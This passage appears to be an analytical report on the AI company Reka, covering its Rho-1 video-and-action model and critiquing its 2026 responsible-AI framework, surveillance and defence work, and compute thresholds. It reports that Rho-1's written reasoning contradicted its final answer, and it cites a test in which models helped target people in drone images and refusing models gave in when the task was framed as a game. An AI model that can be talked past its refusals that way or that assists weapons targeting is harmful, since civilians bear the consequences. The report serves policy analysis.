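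This is slow because each step requires at least one pass through the whole network. Reka's generator also made extra passes with a "negative" description and steered the result away from that description to improve quality. It needed more than 100 passes in total for each short segment of video. Reka reduced the number of passes through step distillation, in which a copy of the model learns to do in one step what the original does in several. According to Reka, the new version was 11.8 times faster, and human raters in a blind test found no major loss of quality. It produces 24 frames a second at 720p, a common high-definition format, on a single server with H100 chips. Each segment continues from the last frame of the one before, so the video can go on indefinitely while the user types new instructions.

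### Rho-1

Rho-1, which Reka previewed on 5 October 2026, combines these abilities in one model of 19 billion parameters. Reka's *Rho-1* (2026) calls it an "omni-reasoning model", Reka's term for a single network that understands, generates and reasons about several kinds of data. In most AI products that handle video, a central model plans the work and passes requests to separate specialist models. Reka argues that each handover takes time and that a specialist receives only its own request, not the whole conversation.

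The network has two parallel streams of layers. The understanding stream takes in text, images and video and writes text by predicting the next token, as a chatbot does. The generation stream takes in a noisy, compressed version of an image or video and predicts how to remove the noise, which the distilled version of Rho-1 does in eight passes. A decoder then turns the result into pixels.

The streams share attention, so the model can use everything in the conversation while it is generating a video. They also share a memory called a key-value cache, which stores what the model has computed about earlier tokens so that it does not have to compute it again. Finished images and videos go into the same memory as the text. Rho-1 has separate machinery for understanding and generating, so it is less uniform than "a single neural network" suggests, but both parts work from the same information.

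Reka demonstrated this with a session of five requests. The user first asked for an aerial view of a red-and-white lighthouse at midday, and Rho-1 wrote reasoning and a description of the shot before making the picture. For the second request, it drew a box around the lighthouse, and for the third, it animated the picture as if a drone were flying towards it. The user's fourth request was for a snowstorm with the same buildings and camera movement, and Rho-1 produced a second video.

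Last, the user asked what had changed between the two videos. Rho-1's written reasoning wrongly described the first as "clear, sunny, with falling snow", when the snow was only in the second. Its final answer was correct and described the first video as a clear, sunny day. This mismatch shows that the written reasoning is not a reliable record of how the model reaches an answer.

The last answer is also weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because the user had asked for the snowstorm one request earlier and that text was still in the model's memory. Rho-1 could have described the change from the text alone. A better test would be to show it two unfamiliar videos or ask about a difference nobody had requested. The session does show that one model can draw, locate, animate, edit and describe the same scene without using another model, though Reka chose the example and shortened the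 waits for playback.

The most practical claim about Rho-1 is its speed. The distilled version can make a 5.3-second clip in roughly one second, according to gen-ai.news' *Reka Releases Rho-1* (2026). A robot could use a model that fast to simulate what might happen before it acts, if the simulated physics is right. Reka's own benchmark shows that this is hard to check automatically. Rho-1 can also output robot actions as tokens, but the lighthouse session doesn't include a robot. Reka has not released the weights, so outside researchers can't run the model on their own machines.

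### Reka's standing in late 2026

Reka has strong competition in robotics from other specialists. Two weeks before Rho-1 appeared, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) introduced a robot-control model that was also developed from a video and image generator. It has only 7 billion parameters, and its weights are free to download. Black Forest Labs' own announcement says the model has the highest success rate on RoboLab-120, a public leaderboard that Nvidia's researchers host. Others can test the model, which is an advantage over Rho-1.

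General models are moving into the same field. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The results were impressive after five attempts, which suggests that a robotics company can't count on general models staying bad at physical tasks. Painting allows time for a large model to run, though, so small, fast models are still needed for quicker tasks such as catching a falling cup.

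Reka now compares its models mainly with other small ones. In 2024 it compared Core with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but in the 2026 speed tests it compared Edge mainly with models that have 8 and 9 billion parameters.

Reka's retreat from general models is sensible because it could not have matched the leading laboratories' spending, and video and small models were already its strengths in 2024. Edge builds directly on those strengths, and its customers may care more about speed, memory and privacy than about graduate-level science. Rho-1 is riskier because it competes on quality with both specialist and general models. GPT-5.5, a general model, has the best score on Reka's own physics test, so it is doubtful that specialising in the physical world will be enough to keep Reka ahead there.

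## Reka's safety policy and what it leaves out

Reka reported no safety tests when it described its first models in 2024. Ormazabal and colleagues tested Core on contracts, film plots and medicine, and it averaged 81.3% on three medical benchmarks, compared with 81.0% for GPT-4. They did not report how often the models refused dangerous requests or how easily a user could talk them out of refusing, though Reka may have run such tests privately. They explained how post-training taught the models to give answers people preferred, but not whether it covered harmful requests. The Reka team cited a document OpenAI had already published on the risks of GPT-4V.

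Reka's policy, the *Responsible AI, Model Risk, Ethics & Governance Framework*, came two years later and is dated 21 July 2026 (Reka, 2026). Reka calls it a "proposed policy framework" and warns in a note that words such as "must" do not mean every control is already in place. The same note refers to the time "when this policy was approved", so it is unclear whether the policy was in force. The framework is therefore much stronger evidence of what Reka intends than of what it does.

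### Bans, risk classes and approval

Reka says it will not knowingly build, sell or support face recognition of any kind, including the one-to-one matching that unlocks a phone. It prohibits anyone from using its technology to aim or fire a weapon, or as part of a targeting system, even if a person nominally stays in charge. Reka also rules out discriminatory profiling, predictive policing and scores that rate how dangerous someone is from their appearance or associations.

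Other bans concern what people do with the output. An AI alert may not be the sole basis for an arrest, a fine, the use of force, or a decision about someone's job, housing or credit. This rule is weaker than the one on faces, because an alert can still start the process that ends in an arrest.

Reka sorts every use into one of four classes before the system gets access to real data.

| Class | What belongs in it | What Reka requires |
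|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Banned uses, and any whose risk Reka cannot reduce enough | The use may not go ahead |
| High risk | Monitoring of public spaces, work close to law enforcement, sensitive data, vulnerable people | Formal assessment and senior approval |
| Moderate risk | Limited consequences and data, with meaningful human review | A named owner's approval and proportionate tests |
| Low risk | Internal experiments and minor assistance with non-sensitive data | Basic security, documentation and rules of use |

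A high-risk use needs a legitimate purpose, a review of privacy and data rights, and satisfactory results on accuracy, fairness and misuse. The customer must have trained operators and agree by contract to restrictions and audits. Plans for monitoring and withdrawing the system must be ready, and someone with authority must accept the remaining risk in writing. None of these requirements can be waived to meet a commercial deadline.

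The decision belongs to Dani Yogatama, the chief executive, or a person he appoints. Reka says it should not rest solely with whoever is commercially responsible for the project, but Yogatama is responsible for the whole company's sales. The board becomes involved only "where appropriate". Employees can raise concerns without retaliation, and a credible concern can pause a launch. Reka makes outside advice optional. A company with about 50 staff could reasonably require an outside reviewer for its riskiest decisions, though a separate safety department would be a lot to ask.

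### A turnstile alert from start to finish

Reka's example of an acceptable use is an alert that a person crossed a turnstile barrier. A transit operator that wanted such alerts at one station would first complete a use-case record stating the benefit, the cameras and hours, who will receive the alerts and what they may do. The record would also have to cover possible mistakes, less intrusive alternatives, how long the operator will keep the video, and how passengers can complain. Reka and the operator would each name a person responsible.

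Detecting fare evasion on video is high risk because it monitors a public space and may lead to a fine. Reka recommends the wording "A person crossed over or under the turnstile barrier", which anyone can check against the video, over "Possible fare evader", which includes a guess about intent. Someone might climb over because the gate rejected a valid ticket. This is only a recommendation, and customers write their own prompts.

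The system then runs in "shadow mode", in which staff compare its alerts with what happened but don't act on them. The trial has to include the station's normal lighting, crowds, clothing and mobility aids. Reka warns that overall accuracy is not enough. For example, if 20,000 people pass through in a day and 200 of them jump the barrier, a model that catches 95% of the jumpers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will produce 190 correct alerts and 198 false ones. It classifies about 99% of passengers correctly, yet more than half of its alerts are wrong. Reka also wants error rates for groups such as people on crutches, because the system is unfair to them if they are the subject of many of the false alerts.

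If the results are good enough, Yogatama or his delegate can approve live use. Each alert should show the operator the clip, the time, the camera and the definition of the event. A trained person reviews the clip and its context before anyone approaches the passenger. Reka and the transit operator must also have agreed on what independent evidence a fine requires. The system may not issue fines in bulk on its own. Afterwards, staff sample the alerts for errors and track complaints, and poor results can lead to suspension.

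This procedure is sensible and deals with the mistakes a camera system is most likely to make, but it sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum rate of false alerts. The people running each project choose its pass mark, and they have to do so before the final test only "where practicable". Reka keeps the evidence for audits by customers but does not promise to publish it, so passengers would have to trust that the trial went well.

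### Customers' own machines and open weights

Customers can run Reka's models on their own machines, which helps privacy but makes the safety policy harder to enforce. Reka concedes that in such cases it may never see the prompts, outputs or logs, and that it cannot block every banned use. It relies on checks before the sale, contracts and reports of misuse, and promises to cut off offenders where it has "the contractual and technical ability to act".

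That ability may be small. Reka offers defence customers a version with no connection to outside networks and "No external telemetry". The model's weights stay entirely on the customer's equipment, so Reka could end its support but probably could not switch the model off. Its best chance to prevent misuse is before delivery, when it has promised to examine the customer's intended use. If that use later changes, Reka will learn of it only if somebody reports it, and its bans cover only what it supports "knowingly".

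The framework does not mention open weights. Reka promotes the open-weight Edge model of 2026 for surveillance and for detecting objects from drones, but people can download it without completing a use-case record or running a shadow trial. Edge's licence gives Reka some influence over larger companies, which must negotiate before using the model commercially. Flash 3's Apache 2.0 licence does not restrict what people use the model for, so Reka's list of bans does not bind them. Reka also cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

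Reka says customers are responsible for the systems they operate. This is reasonable for a transit agency with a contract and trained staff, and any developer that sells software for private machines has a similar problem. It is a poor answer for open weights, where there may be no customer to hold responsible. Before releasing a model, Reka could at least test what it will help with and publish the results.

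### Police and defence work

Some of Reka's marketing may conflict with its policy. An undated Reka page for security and government customers lists "re-identification" as a speciality, which usually means recognising the same person on different cameras. The framework bans this when it uses faces or other biometric signals, but perhaps not when it uses clothing. Another page says that Reka's video product detects "suspicious activities", and the framework gives almost the same phrase as an example of a prompt that needs greater caution.

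Police already use Reka's technology. Reka (2025) quoted a police department in Ohio praising Turing, a partner's investigation system, and described how a detective could search footage for a white sedan with a particular number plate. A plate can identify a car's owner almost as well as a face can, but the framework has no specific rule on plates. Under the framework, customers are responsible for such searches and should log them and limit who may run them.

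Reka's defence work is harder to reconcile with the bans. In October 2025, Reka announced that it had joined a network of companies set up by Oracle, the database and cloud company, to supply defence technology to the United States and its allies (Reka, 2025). Oracle has since promoted Reka's video software for classified missions. When Reka announced its merger with Moonvalley in June 2026, it listed "autonomous defense" first among the uses of its models, without defining the term. The framework, dated less than six weeks later, names media, sports and physical security among the fields it covers but does not mention defence customers.

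The phrase can also describe harmless uses. A camera that watches the fence of a military base and alerts a guard is much like the turnstile system. Reka explicitly allows carefully reviewed uses meant to protect life, and gives the examples of detecting smoke, a person on train tracks or an abandoned dangerous object. Shooting down an incoming missile would also protect life, but using software to aim the interceptor would break Reka's ban on aiming weapons.

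The rule is unclear about reconnaissance. Suppose a drone uses a Reka model to find vehicles and sends their positions to headquarters, where an officer decides whether to order a strike. The ban on targeting components seems to cover this even though a person makes the decision. But the same drone could be used to search for stranded civilians, and the model would perform the same task. Reka gives no test for distinguishing the two uses, and it could not check how the model was being used on a disconnected military network.

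The model itself could refuse, but refusals are currently an unreliable safeguard. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a test that asked several developers' models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. The models usually complied and often targeted civilians, and those that refused gave in when the testers presented the task as a game. Reka is therefore right not to rely on refusals alone. Its ban on targeting is clear and unusually strict about the human "in the loop", but it depends on Reka turning down defence contracts that it invites through its marketing.

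### Video generation and robots

Reka wrote the framework for vision-language models, whose only output is text. Eleven weeks later it previewed Rho-1, which also generates video and can output robot actions. Reka had already said in June that the merged company would concentrate on a model that could perceive, simulate and act.

Parts of the framework apply easily to Rho-1. Reka mentions "appropriate disclosure for generated or transformed content", and its rules on privacy and data rights do not depend on what a model produces. But the bans do not specifically mention fake videos of real people, and Reka does not require a watermark or other mark identifying a video as generated.

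Robot actions are a bigger problem because the main safeguard is human review. A guard can watch a clip before approaching a passenger, but nobody can review every movement of a robot arm in advance. The most useful rule for robots is a general requirement that a system default to a known safe state when its AI component fails. Reka does not explain what a safe state would be for a robot carrying something heavy, or how hard a machine may push when a person is nearby.

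Mateusz Malinowski, who joined Reka from Moonvalley, argued in the merger announcement that simulation would make AI "much safer" because robots could reason about consequences before acting. This could help if the simulations are accurate, but Reka's physics benchmark gives reasons to doubt that they are. A better remedy is the review that the framework calls for after any material change to a model or product. Rho-1 is such a change, and a revised framework should have a section on robots.

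### Catastrophic risks and small models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind organised their safety frameworks around capability thresholds. A threshold is a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that requires specific safeguards once a model has it. These laboratories have also tested whether their models deceive people or resist human control.

In its safety framework, Reka promises to assess new capabilities for misuse before release and to try to break its own systems, and it counts "loss of human oversight" as an incident to report. But the framework does not say what level of ability would make Reka hold back a model, and it includes no test for deception. It cites two general standards for managing AI risk, one from the American standards agency NIST and one from the international body ISO, but does not claim to conform fully to either. It does not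 mention the safety commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 or the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it doesn't show whether Reka has signed either.

The case for leaving all this out is that Reka's models are small. A common measure of size is training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. The standard estimate is six operations per parameter per token, about two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. For the 2024 Flash, with 21 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens, that is 6 × 21 billion × 5 trillion, or about 6 × 10^23 operations. For the 2024 Edge, it is about 2 × 10^23. Both figures exclude images, video and audio, so the true totals are higher.

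Rho-1 probably took more computation. If Reka trained it on 320 H100s for 90 days, at 40% of each chip's peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, the total would be about 10^24 operations. Above 10^25 operations, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. Reka would have needed about ten times as many chips to reach that threshold in the same time. California's 2025 law on frontier models set its threshold at 10^26.

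Core may have come close to the threshold of 10^25 operations. Reka published neither the model's size nor its training data, but the number of chips gives an upper limit. If all 2,500 H100s and 2,500 A100s had worked on Core at 40% of peak speed from mid-December 2023 until its release in April, they would have performed about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. They could not all have worked on Core, because they were in separate clusters and Flash and Edge needed some of them. A more realistic guess is 2,000 H100s for three months, or about 6 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI's list of 33 models at or above 10^25, from about the middle of 2025, does not include Core. However, Epoch also had 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out, so Core's absence from the list does not prove that it was below 10^25.

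Compute is an imperfect guide to danger. Core roughly matched the original GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. If the guess for Core is right, Reka needed less than a third as much. Epoch AI notes that algorithms become more efficient over time, so a new model below a fixed limit can match older ones above it. A fixed limit also covers more models as training runs grow. Epoch AI identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 operations and projected about 30 by the start of 2027.

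Small size can be an advantage to someone planning harm. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the research institute GovAI, explains that enemies can jam a drone's connection to a distant data centre, so militaries want models small enough to run on board. GovAI adds that such models have narrower abilities, which supports the case for regulating small models more lightly when the concern is biological weapons, but not when it is drones. Edge is the kind of model that fits on a small device, and its weights are public.

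Robots need safety tests for a different reason. A model that controls a robot can score well on ordinary tests and still have a serious fault. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a robot model that accurately predicted movements in data it had not seen in training. It had learned to continue whatever motion was already under way, so it could not start moving when the developer deployed it. That fault was harmless, but a robot that had learned to keep moving and never stop would be dangerous. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Poria, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) lists safety among the unsolved problems of models that control robots.

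Reka should publish safety tests before it releases a model's weights, because it cannot withdraw them, and before it lets Rho-1 control a robot near people. It does not need to copy a large laboratory's whole safety framework. Its models are unlikely to give much help with a biological weapon that stronger open models could not already give, and wrongful arrests are a more immediate danger from its products. The work would be modest for a small company, since Reka already builds careful benchmarks. It could start by testing whether Edge will pick out people for a drone to attack.
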